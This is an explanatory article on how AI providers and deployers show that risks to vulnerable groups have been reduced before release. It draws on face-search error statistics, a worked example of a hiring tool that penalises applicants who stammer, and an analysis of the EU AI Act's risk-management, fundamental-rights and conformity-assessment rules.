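# Showing that AI risks to vulnerable groups have been remedied before deployment

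## What has to be shown before release, and for whom

Law or government policy often requires an organisation to show that an AI system will not do unacceptable harm before releasing it, if the system can affect people's rights or safety. The evidence has to cover the dangers the organisation found, what it did about them and how much danger remains. It also has to cover the people the system might fail, since a system can work well for almost everyone and fail badly for a small group. Governments, courts and campaigners have argued over such evidence for police face search in Britain, an immigration app in the United States, a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam and software that estimates the ages of young asylum seekers.

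US federal policy calls systems of this kind high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The nearest term in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is "high-risk". A human signature alone does not take a system out of the high-impact category. Scott Kupor, who heads the US government's personnel office, writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that if officials simply ratify what hiring software produced, its output is still the principal basis for the decision.

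Responsibility usually falls on two organisations. The EU definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells face search software is a provider, and a police force that uses it is a deployer. A city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both.

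### Looking for a risk, reducing it and accepting the rest

Under the same EU definitions, risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a rare error can be a large risk if the harm is severe. Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, stresses that users and the people and communities affected by the system bear this risk directly.

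Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user's. For example, a provider might sell a face search product whose remaining risk is tolerable only if the police force that buys it trains its staff and checks every result. If the force skips the checks, the public faces a larger risk.

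Remediation means removing a known risk, or reducing it to a stated limit, with evidence that the change worked. If a developer retrains a face recognition model on more varied photographs but never tests it again, nobody knows whether the retraining remedied the risk.

An organisation that says it has "addressed" a risk may mean that it looked for the risk, that it reduced the risk, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

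Showing that a developer looked for a risk requires a test that could have found it. A test that includes hardly any members of the group at risk may find no problem for that reason alone, and NIST cautions that failing to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low. Showing that the developer reduced the risk requires the same measurement before and after the change, on the same sort of people. If a system's error rate for some group falls from 8% to 4%, that is a reduction, but 4% may still be too high.

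Measurement cannot settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013) entry defines such a risk as one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". NIST sets no limit in its framework, reasoning that acceptable risk depends heavily on the application, and warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. Somebody therefore has to choose a limit and answer for it. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk for the sake of its objectives, but with high-impact AI it is mostly other people who bear the risk. A police force that accepts some rate of false matches accepts it on behalf of the people it wrongly identifies. The EU AI Act keeps all these steps separate, as the European Commission's *Article 9* page shows, and a provider has to complete every one of them.

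Organisations use several procedures to produce and check the evidence. Risk management is the ongoing one, starting before release and continuing afterwards because use reveals problems that testing missed. NIST adopts the international standard's definition of it as the coordinated activities by which an organisation directs and controls itself with regard to risk.

An impact assessment is a written account of whom a system may affect, how it may affect them, and what the organisation will do about it. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most federal agencies to complete one before they deploy high-impact AI. The assessment must include a signature from the person who accepts the risk and the findings of a reviewer who did not help develop the system.

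A conformity assessment establishes whether a system meets its legal requirements before it is sold or used. Depending on the system, the provider either does the assessment alone or brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess systems. Providers can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

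### Who counts as vulnerable

A group is vulnerable to an AI system if its members are more exposed to harm from it than other people are. The system may make errors about them more often, or its errors may harm them more. A wrong age estimate delays an adult buying beer by a few minutes, but it can deprive a child seeking asylum of a place in children's care. Members of the group may also be less able to contest the result, like a detained migrant without a lawyer or a benefit claimant who never learns that a model flagged her file.

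These sources are independent of one another, so a developer that brings every group's error rate to the same level has dealt with only the first. The child and the beer buyer might still face very different risks even if their error rates were identical.

Some philosophers dislike the phrase "vulnerable group". *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) sets out the main objections. Florencia Luna, who writes on research ethics, argues for "layers, not labels": a person is vulnerable to something in particular, under certain conditions, and the layers change as her circumstances do. Erinn Gilson adds that the label can locate the problem in people's bodies or identities when it lies in what exposes them. Their view seems right, and it leads to better tests. For a police face search, "people of a given ethnic group whose photographs the police hold" is a better description of who is at risk than "ethnic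 minorities", because it includes how the harm would reach them.

A definition of vulnerability can also be too broad to identify a specific group. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how exposed and sensitive seven kinds of actor were to AI risks. They judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data the least. The ratings give some indication of whom mistakes harm, but a test plan cannot treat the whole public as its vulnerable group.

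Counts of past harm suggest that the narrower category matters. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) classified the victims in a public database of AI incidents and found harm to vulnerable individuals in 34% of them, compared with 39% for the general public and 35% for users. These groups overlap a lot. The figures are shares of recorded incidents, so they don't measure anyone's chance of harm. They may also be too low for people who have trouble complaining, since incidents are recorded only if someone reports them.

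Being vulnerable is also different from having a legally protected characteristic. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine such characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, and restricts discrimination on those grounds. It covers a fifty-year-old white man's race, sex and age just as it covers anyone else's. But he is not especially exposed to false matches in British police face searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluation found very few false matches in searches for white men.

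The reverse case appears in guidance from the Home Office (2026), the British interior ministry, for staff who search passport and immigration photographs. It warns that a search might reveal a victim of domestic violence who has changed her name. The Equality Act does not list being such a victim as a protected characteristic, but exposure could put her in danger. Even a correct match can harm her, so a table of error rates by race and sex would not show this risk.

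### How a face search works

Face recognition does two different jobs. In one-to-one verification, software compares a face with a single stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In one-to-many identification, it compares a face with a whole collection in order to find out who the person is. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office guide, explains that British police do the second. A search of photographs after a crime goes roughly like this:

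1. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. This is the probe image.
2. Software finds the face and converts its features into a set of numbers, called a template.
3. The software compares the template with those of the photographs in a reference database, and gives each comparison a similarity score.
4. It ranks the results and returns the best ones as a candidate list. If the operators have set a match threshold, the list leaves out everyone who scores below it.
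5. A trained operator looks at the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the probe image. If so, an investigating officer makes further checks.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that the score is not the probability of a match. Developers choose their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and others running into the thousands, and the same score can mean something different in the next version of a product. A threshold that worked for one algorithm is therefore no evidence that the same threshold will work for another.

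Testers need two kinds of search to measure accuracy. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a candidate above the threshold. A search counts once toward the false positive rate whether it returns one wrong person or ten.

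Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the system miss more correct matches. Grother, who works on face recognition at NIST, uses a made-up candidate list in slides from 2026, with top scores of 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. With a threshold of 3.0, a reviewer sees only the first face. If that face belongs to a stranger, it is a false positive that a threshold of 3.2 would have prevented. If the right person is the one at 2.998, the threshold of 3.0 hides them, and a lower threshold that showed them would also return more strangers in other searches. Photographs of the same person and of lookalikes produce overlapping scores, so no threshold avoids both errors completely.

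Investigators sometimes review a fixed number of top candidates instead of using a threshold, so that they miss fewer people. But as the National Physical Laboratory notes, a search without a threshold returns candidates even when the person is not in the database, and every one of them is then a false positive. The reviewer has to work out whether the top candidate is the right person or a stranger who looks similar. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes software that estimates which it is, in the hope of preventing wrongful arrests, and reports similar accuracy across demographic groups.

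Human review is a safeguard, and careful agencies require it. The Home Office tells immigration officers with direct access to its search system that a "high" score is not definitive and that a second officer must confirm any match. But a test of the algorithm measures the risk before anyone has reviewed the list, so separate evidence is needed to show how much of that risk the reviewers remove.

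Database size matters too. One-to-one verification has one chance to go wrong, and a search has as many chances as there are photographs. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula for algorithms that treat a search as N separate comparisons:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Here FPIR is the false positive identification rate, and FMR is the false match rate, the chance that a single comparison of two different people scores above the threshold. When FPIR is small, it is approximately N × FMR. With an FMR of one in ten million and a database of 100,000 photographs, about 1% of searches for people who are not in the database would return a false match. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and for a database of that size the formula gives about 81%. This calculation doesn't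 establish the police system's actual rate, because a significant minority of algorithms work differently and some keep the rate steady as the database grows. But a tiny error rate in verification is still poor evidence of a low error rate in identification.

False match rates also differ between groups, and a system usually applies one fixed threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust to the person in the probe image. At that threshold, one group can get more false matches and fewer misses than another. Better photographs would not necessarily fix this, because NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, which causes them even in pristine images. In one result that NIST highlights, searches for East Asian women gave false positives about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. The test database held about 3.4 times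 as many East Asian women, and more photographs give more chances of a false match, but that difference is far too small to explain a factor of 200.

Who suffers from a false match depends on the use. The National Physical Laboratory points out that when police search a database with a picture from a crime scene, a false match directly affects the stranger in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. When a camera checks passers-by against a watchlist, the person affected is the passer-by, whom officers stop. An organisation therefore has to know how it will use the software before it can say whose error rate matters.

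### How an average hides a group

Suppose a system has an error rate of 0.1% for 95% of people and 4% for the other 5%. If 100,000 people each use it once, the larger group experiences 95 errors and the smaller group 200, for an average rate of about 0.3%. The system would pass a test that required an average below 0.5%, even though the smaller group has forty times the error rate of the larger one and experiences about two-thirds of all errors.

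The average can also improve when the small group's error rate doesn't. If the developer halves the large group's error rate, the average drops to about 0.25%, but the small group's rate is still 4%. The new average doesn't prove remediation, because the reduction went entirely to the people who already had the lower error rate.

Reporting the rate for each group separately can still hide differences within a group. A group with a 4% rate might consist of men at almost zero and women at nearly 8%. Splitting the group further would reveal this, but each split leaves fewer test subjects per group and makes each estimate less certain. A developer cannot test every possible subgroup well, so it has to decide beforehand which ones to recruit in large enough numbers. To choose sensibly, it needs some idea of who would be hurt and how badly.

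## The EU AI Act's test for acceptable remaining risk

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must identify its risks, reduce them, test the result and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The article sets no numerical limit for "acceptable", such as a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that nothing from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines gives a specific method for calculating risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes the rules as deliberately open-ended, which leaves the provider to judge how large a risk is.

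A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates what the provider has to decide. The tool transcribes job applicants' recorded answers and scores them for content, fluency and pace, and employers interview the highest scorers. It takes marks off when applicants who stammer repeat a sound or get stuck before a word, although a stammer has no bearing on whether they can do most jobs. Suppose that out of every 10,000 applicants who could do the job well, 100 stammer. The tool wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 fluent applicants (5%) and 40 of the 100 who stammer (40%).

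Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so Article 9 would cover this tool. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or security purposes, so the tool might be illegal if it also claimed to detect nervousness or enthusiasm.

### Finding the risks and estimating them

Article 9 requires the provider to run a documented risk management system and keep reviewing it throughout the tool's life. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the first step is to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended. The effect on people who stammer is easy to foresee, since any engineer who writes a fluency score can ask who will do badly on it. Other answers to that question include people with Parkinson's disease, people who have had a stroke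 and people answering in their third language, and Article 9 doesn't define where a reasonable search for such risks ends.

The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks from the intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, if the provider designed the tool to rank applicants for telephone sales, it can foresee that some employer will use it for warehouse jobs, where fluency hardly matters. Another employer might reject everyone below a fixed score without listening to the recordings.

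The estimate depends a lot on what the provider counts. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a probability is ambiguous until somebody defines the events it covers. If the tool treated applicants who stammer like everyone else, it would wrongly reject 5 of them rather than 40. The additional 35 people are 0.35% of all qualified applicants but 35% of those who stammer. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants its risk to look small will prefer the first. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers and deployers choose the method themselves.

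The 40% rate is also ambiguous. Every applicant who stammers might have a 40% chance of rejection each time she applies. Or the tool might accept everyone with a mild stammer and always reject the 40% with a severe one, who then can't get any job for which an employer uses the tool. The harm to those people is much worse, though the measured rate is the same.

After release, the provider has to evaluate any other risks it finds in its monitoring data. Monitoring could easily miss the risk to applicants who stammer, because employers often don't know who stammers and rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed.

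Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it does not cover an employer's own prejudice against people who stammer. Read literally, the limit also excludes risks that nobody can reasonably reduce, which are the ones where acceptability matters most. This is very unlikely to be the intention, and a provider can usually eliminate such a risk by leaving out the feature that causes it.

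### Reducing them in the prescribed order

Providers have to start with the design, then add controls, and only then rely on information and training. This order makes sense because a design change protects every applicant automatically, while instructions protect applicants only if an employer reads and follows them.

The provider must eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible". It could stop scoring fluency and pace, and score only the transcript. This removes the direct penalty, but speech recognition may garble stammered words, so suppose the tool still wrongly rejects 15 of the 100. The provider could remove the rest of the problem by having everybody type their answers. That would be easy to build, but the provider would no longer be selling a tool that scores speech. Article 9 leaves open whether "feasible" means anything engineers can build or only what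 they can build while keeping the product, so it is unclear whether the provider has to go that far.

The provider adds controls, where appropriate, for risks that design cannot eliminate. Here it could let any applicant type instead of speaking, without giving a reason. If half of those who stammer choose to type, and the tool wrongly rejects 5% of people who type, the expected number of wrong rejections drops to 10, with 2.5 among those who type and 7.5 among those who speak. The provider still has to judge whether typing is a fair alternative. Employers might distrust typed answers because an AI model can write them. A human reviewer, whom the provider added as another safeguard, might then mark typed answers down. Article 9 requires providers to consider how the measures they take for the Act's different requirements might interact in this way.

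Finally, the provider informs employers and, where appropriate, trains them. It could report the error rate for people who stammer and tell employers to mention the typing option in every invitation. If this raises the share who type to 80%, the tool will wrongly reject 7 of the 100, 4 who typed and 3 who spoke. The provider has to consider how much knowledge and training it can expect employers to have, and it can't expect a small bakery to study a technical manual.

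Over the three steps, wrong rejections among the 100 fall from 40 to 7, while the tool's average error rate for all applicants falls only from 5.35% to 5.02%.

### Testing against limits set in advance

Providers have to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. This stops a provider from measuring an error rate of 7% and then calling anything below 8% acceptable. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, might commit to wrongly rejecting qualified applicants who stammer at most two percentage points more often than fluent ones. If the tool wrongly rejected 7% of qualified applicants who stammer and 5% of fluent ones, it would just meet that limit but would fail a one-point limit. Article 9 requires only that the thresholds suit the tool's intended purpose, which is little help in choosing between those limits.

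The company would also need a large test. With 100 test subjects who stammer, a measured rate of 7% has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is too wide to tell whether the tool meets either limit. By the usual statistical conventions, reliably detecting a true difference between 7% and 5% would take around 2,200 people who stammer and as many fluent speakers. Article 9 permits testing in real-world conditions but doesn't require it. Such a test would be valuable for this tool because a laboratory test can't measure how many employers mention the typing option.

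To find the test subjects, the company has to record who stammers, which is probably health data and therefore specially restricted. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's rules on this. Providers of high-risk systems may, in exceptional cases, use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They may not pass the data on to others, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not earlier. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so an employer could check its own results, though the extension does not require it to. These rules already apply, so the company could use them to test its tool now.

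Article 9 mentions vulnerable people in one paragraph, which requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate", on other vulnerable groups. The company therefore has to consider sixteen-year-olds who apply for apprenticeships, but has some discretion over whether to consider people who stammer. The paragraph requires only that providers consider these impacts, and doesn't require a separate error rate for any group or any particular result.

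### Acceptable for each hazard and overall

The test for remaining risk gives vulnerable groups more protection, because the risk must be "judged to be acceptable" both for each hazard (a potential source of harm) and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement is meant to catch small risks that add up, as they might for an applicant who stammers, has a strong regional accent and records her answers on a cheap phone. The judgement about each hazard prevents a provider from excusing one serious risk by pointing to several small ones.

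How much this helps depends on how the provider defines its hazards. A provider that treats wrong rejection as a single hazard can report an average error rate of 5.02%, which hides the higher rate for people who stammer. If it treats wrong rejection because of a stammer as a separate hazard, it has to justify a 15% error rate for those who still speak their answers. The wording permits either approach, but the narrow definition fits better with the separate duty to consider vulnerable groups. Only the narrow definition would also reveal a harm that is small on average but severe for a few people.

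Under the Act, remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider does, and no outside body has to check the provider's judgement before a hiring tool is sold.

### How the wording changed

The phrase comes from product safety law, and some lawyers think it is poorly suited to protecting rights. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls it "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit worry in *The EU AI Act* that by mixing product safety law with rights law, the Act may do too little for both safety and rights.

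EU institutions disagreed about the wording from the start. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, compared the drafts while negotiations were under way. The main differences, with the final text added, were these:

| | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
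| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Absent | Included | Absent |
| Involving experts and outside stakeholders | Absent | When relevant | Absent |

The final text kept Parliament's phrase about technical feasibility but dropped its word "reasonably", the weighing of benefits and the role for outsiders. The restriction to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce came from the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

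The compromise can be read in two ways. High cost doesn't make a measure technically infeasible, so on a strict reading the hiring company must take every design measure its engineers can devise. But Article 9 also requires "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in carrying them out, and a provider could argue that these words allow it to consider cost.

### How much reduction is enough

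The possible tests differ on one more measure for the hiring tool. Three applicants a year who stammer are still wrongly rejected because the software garbles their speech. The company could pay people who stammer to record samples and retrain the software on them. Suppose this would cost €50,000 a year and reduce the wrong rejections to one a year, and that the company values each wrong rejection at €10,000 in lost earnings.

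Under the Commission's original wording, "as far as possible", the company has to retrain the software and then keep looking for further measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that this standard is unworkable, because a provider can always do one more thing to reduce risk. They draw on the history of medical devices, where the Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost. A later version of the standard left no room for economic considerations in Europe. The industry group for the notified bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. One trade publication advised putting the economic analysis in a separate document, so the apparently strict rule had encouraged companies to hide how they really decided.

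Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a reasonableness test based on negligence law. Its four factors are how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what the precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the activity's usefulness. They illustrate the last factor with speed limits, which nobody sets at five kilometres per hour, although that would save lives. The test can also count against a product whose provider has done everything feasible, if the remaining risk is too large for the benefits. Judges rarely apply the factors as a formula, and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion between precaution and risk.

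If the company turns the factors into a simple sum, it won't retrain the software, because retraining would cost €50,000 and prevent only €20,000 of harm. A judge weighing the same factors less mechanically might decide otherwise, particularly if the tool shuts the two people affected each year out of work at one employer after another.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest "as low as reasonably practicable" as a possible compromise. Under this standard, familiar from British safety law, a company may skip a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The disproportion may have to be larger when the risk is greater. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* also uses this standard to interpret the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk. Retraining costs two and a half times what it saves, which is arguably not grossly disproportionate, so the company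 would probably have to do it. The standard therefore protects small groups better than a simple comparison of costs and benefits, but the result still depends on valuing a wrong rejection at €10,000. If the company valued it at €1,000, retraining would cost 25 times what it saves, and the company could refuse.

### Can benefits to others make up for it?

A more basic objection is that a provider should not weigh harm to one person's rights against benefits to other people. Suppose that before employers bought the tool, human screeners wrongly rejected 8% of qualified applicants, whether or not they stammered. That is 800 people, including 8 who stammer. After the design change alone, the tool wrongly rejects 510 people, including 15 who stammer. A calculation that counts every wrong rejection equally would support releasing the tool, since 290 fewer people are wrongly rejected. But 7 more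 people who stammer are wrongly rejected than before, and the improvement for fluent applicants doesn't help them.

The objection has a basis in EU law. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must be proportionate and respect the essence of the right. No benefit to others, however large, can justify destroying that essence. The contribution also finds it unclear how the Act balances innovation against rights. Other critics doubt that a provider can do the calculation at all. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, wrote about the 2021 proposal that threats to rights are difficult to quantify, unlike threats of physical harm. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that violations of rights depend so much on context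 that a court has to determine them.

Some weighing is still possible when rights are at stake, however. Gasiola and colleagues read the whole Act as balancing harm to rights against a system's legitimate purposes. They cite the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has exceptions for medical and security purposes. They also conclude that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, so a provider should start from how severe a harm is rather than how rarely it occurs.

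The objection seems most convincing when the provider could get the same benefit with less harm to the few. The hiring company could do so by adding a typing option, which would barely affect fluent applicants. Releasing the tool without that option would be hard to defend, even with 290 fewer wrong rejections. Once the company has taken all three steps, the tool wrongly rejects 7 of the 100 people who stammer, one fewer than the human screeners did. Other applicants then benefit without people who stammer being left worse off as a group, though people who stammer still do worse than fluent applicants.

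"As low as reasonably practicable" is probably the most workable of these standards, but only if the provider applies it to the risk to the vulnerable group rather than the average risk, and does not subtract other people's gains from the group's losses.

Someone still has to decide what counts as gross disproportion, and commercial pressure can influence that decision. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention that Google announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI. They want regulators and affected people to have a say in these judgements, and they doubt that the technical bodies writing the EU's standards have the legitimacy to settle them. Parliament's reference to outside stakeholders would have helped a little. People who stammer are better placed than the company to say whether typing is a fair alternative, but Article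 9 doesn't require the company to ask them.

### The deployer's own assessment

Some deployers have to do an assessment too, under Article 27. The duty was Parliament's achievement, according to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), which credits it with strengthening a Commission proposal that had failed to build rights properly into its treatment of risk. Before deploying the system, the deployer describes:

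- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking account of the provider's information
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs

It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results.

A deployer can supply information the provider lacks, because it knows which jobs it is filling and who applies for them. For example, a hospital hiring laboratory staff could easily tell that fluent speech is irrelevant to the work.

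But many deployers are exempt. Article 27, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, limits the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that buys the hiring tool has to assess it, but an ordinary supermarket chain does not, even if the same woman applies to both. The provider's judgement under Article 9 may be the only one that the AI Act requires before the supermarket uses the tool, though data protection law can require a separate assessment. US rules on impact assessments for federal agencies also leave out private employers.

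Article 27 also has no equivalent of "judged to be acceptable". A hospital could write that the tool may wrongly reject people who stammer, describe a complaints procedure, notify the authority and start using it. Article 27 by itself would not stop the hospital, though equality law might still make it liable for discrimination. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that Article 27's crucial clause is about risks of harm to groups, so the deployer assesses the effect on those groups' rights only indirectly.

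Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may scrutinise a system more rigorously before they deploy it. But the provider's duties are fully harmonised across the EU. A government that wanted better protection for applicants who stammer could therefore require a stricter assessment from its own hospitals, but would have much less room to add to what Article 9 requires of the provider.

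The Digital Omnibus kept the assessment and made it easier to complete. A deployer that has already covered part of it in a data protection impact assessment may now refer to the relevant sections or copy them in. The EU's AI Office must write a questionnaire template that allows for this. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. The worry is realistic for the hiring tool, because a data protection assessment might describe in detail how the hospital stores voice recordings without covering who gets rejected.

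### When the duties begin

Neither Article 9 nor Article 27 applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include employment tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

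The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9, but the Commission can now limit how far the article applies to AI in regulated products if the products' own safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If the hiring company lawfully sells its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without complying with Article 9 unless it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but tools for private employers have no such deadline.

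This gives the company an incentive to keep the fluency score, even though it penalises people who stammer. Removing the score after December 2027 might count as a significant design change, and the whole set of duties would then apply to the tool.

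## How the EU AI Act checks a biometric system before sale

The company behind the hiring tool can assess its own compliance with the AI Act, but a company that sells face search software may need an outside assessor, because biometrics is the only stand-alone high-risk area in which the Act ever requires one. Suppose a company has finished software that compares faces in video recordings with a database of photographs. It wants to sell it to police forces, and to casinos for recognising customers who have asked to be barred from gambling. From 2 December 2027, it will have to write a technical file and complete a conformity assessment before selling to either.

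### Which biometric systems are high-risk

The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Both of the company's markets fit this definition. Other uses of biometric data get different treatment:

| Use | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Building a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras | Prohibited |
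| Inferring a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data | Prohibited, except for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and some police uses |
| Live remote identification by police in public places | Prohibited, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim |
| Other remote identification, live or from recordings | High-risk |
| Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools | High-risk |
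| Verification, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be | Outside the high-risk biometrics category |

The ban on live identification applies to police use, so the company may still sell software that can do it. Where national law allows one of the exceptions, the police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and the software remains high-risk. A conformity assessment doesn't make a use lawful, so a casino could buy compliant software and still break data protection law by scanning every visitor.

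The Act leaves out verification because, according to its recitals, it affects fundamental rights much less than scanning large numbers of people without their involvement. That is true when verification unlocks an office door, but it also controls access to bank accounts and public services. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persist in NIST's latest verification tests. *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* (Brown, 2026) adds that an accurate system can shut out people who cannot provide a usable image or cannot recover on their own after a failure. Article 43 does not protect a blind customer whose banking app keeps rejecting her because she can't line up the camera.

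The classification depends on intended purpose, so a customer who buys verification software and uses it to search for strangers becomes the provider and has to do the assessment. Under the amended rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original seller must help with documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a clause is easy to add to a licence, so most sellers will probably include one.

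### What the technical file contains

Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of the file. The company has to describe the software's purpose, design and training data, its risk management under Article 9, and its plan for monitoring the product after sale. For vulnerable groups, the most important entries are about testing:

- how the company tested the software, and the main characteristics of the test data
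- which measures it used for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory impacts
- why its performance measures suit this particular system
- how accurate the software is for the specific groups on whom customers will use it, as well as overall
- the test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible

An average error rate is therefore not enough. But the annex doesn't set a minimum accuracy for any group, and it doesn't name the groups, so the company could report results by sex and leave out age.

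The file must also describe human oversight. For remote identification, the Act bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, and the provider must design the product accordingly. EU or national law can exempt police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from this rule on the ground that double confirmation is disproportionate. This exception is odd because a wrong match by one of these authorities can lead to an arrest or a deportation, which is usually far more serious than the result of a wrong match at a casino.

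Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the file, which the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies have to accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. The form's usefulness for checking risks to vulnerable groups will depend largely on whether it keeps the separate results for each group.

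### Who carries out the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the article's two procedures. The lighter one is internal control, which involves nobody outside the company. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical file shows the software complies, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the file.

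In the other procedure, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. Under Annex VII of the Act, it can get access to the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the company's tests don't satisfy it. If nothing else is enough, it can inspect the trained model. A company whose training data fails the Act's requirements has to retrain the software before it can apply again. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, and the notified body audits the quality management system during that time.

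Providers in the other stand-alone areas, such as employment and education, always use internal control. A biometrics provider may choose it only after applying harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The provider must use a notified body if neither is available or if it applied only part of a standard. If a standard is published with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

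Our company can choose any notified body for its casino product. For software that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the notified body is the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act after products go on sale, so the company can't choose a lenient assessor. Member states must give this role to their data protection authority or a similarly independent body. This safeguard applies only within the notified body procedure, however. Once harmonised standards exist, a company that has applied them fully can assess its own police software instead.

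The Omnibus made the EU's AI Office generally responsible for any outside assessment of a high-risk system that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The Office has a notified body do the assessment, and the company pays for it.

After the assessment, the company signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a section that the public can't see, so someone who suspects that face search led to her arrest can't look up which product the police bought.

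### Changes after sale and urgent use

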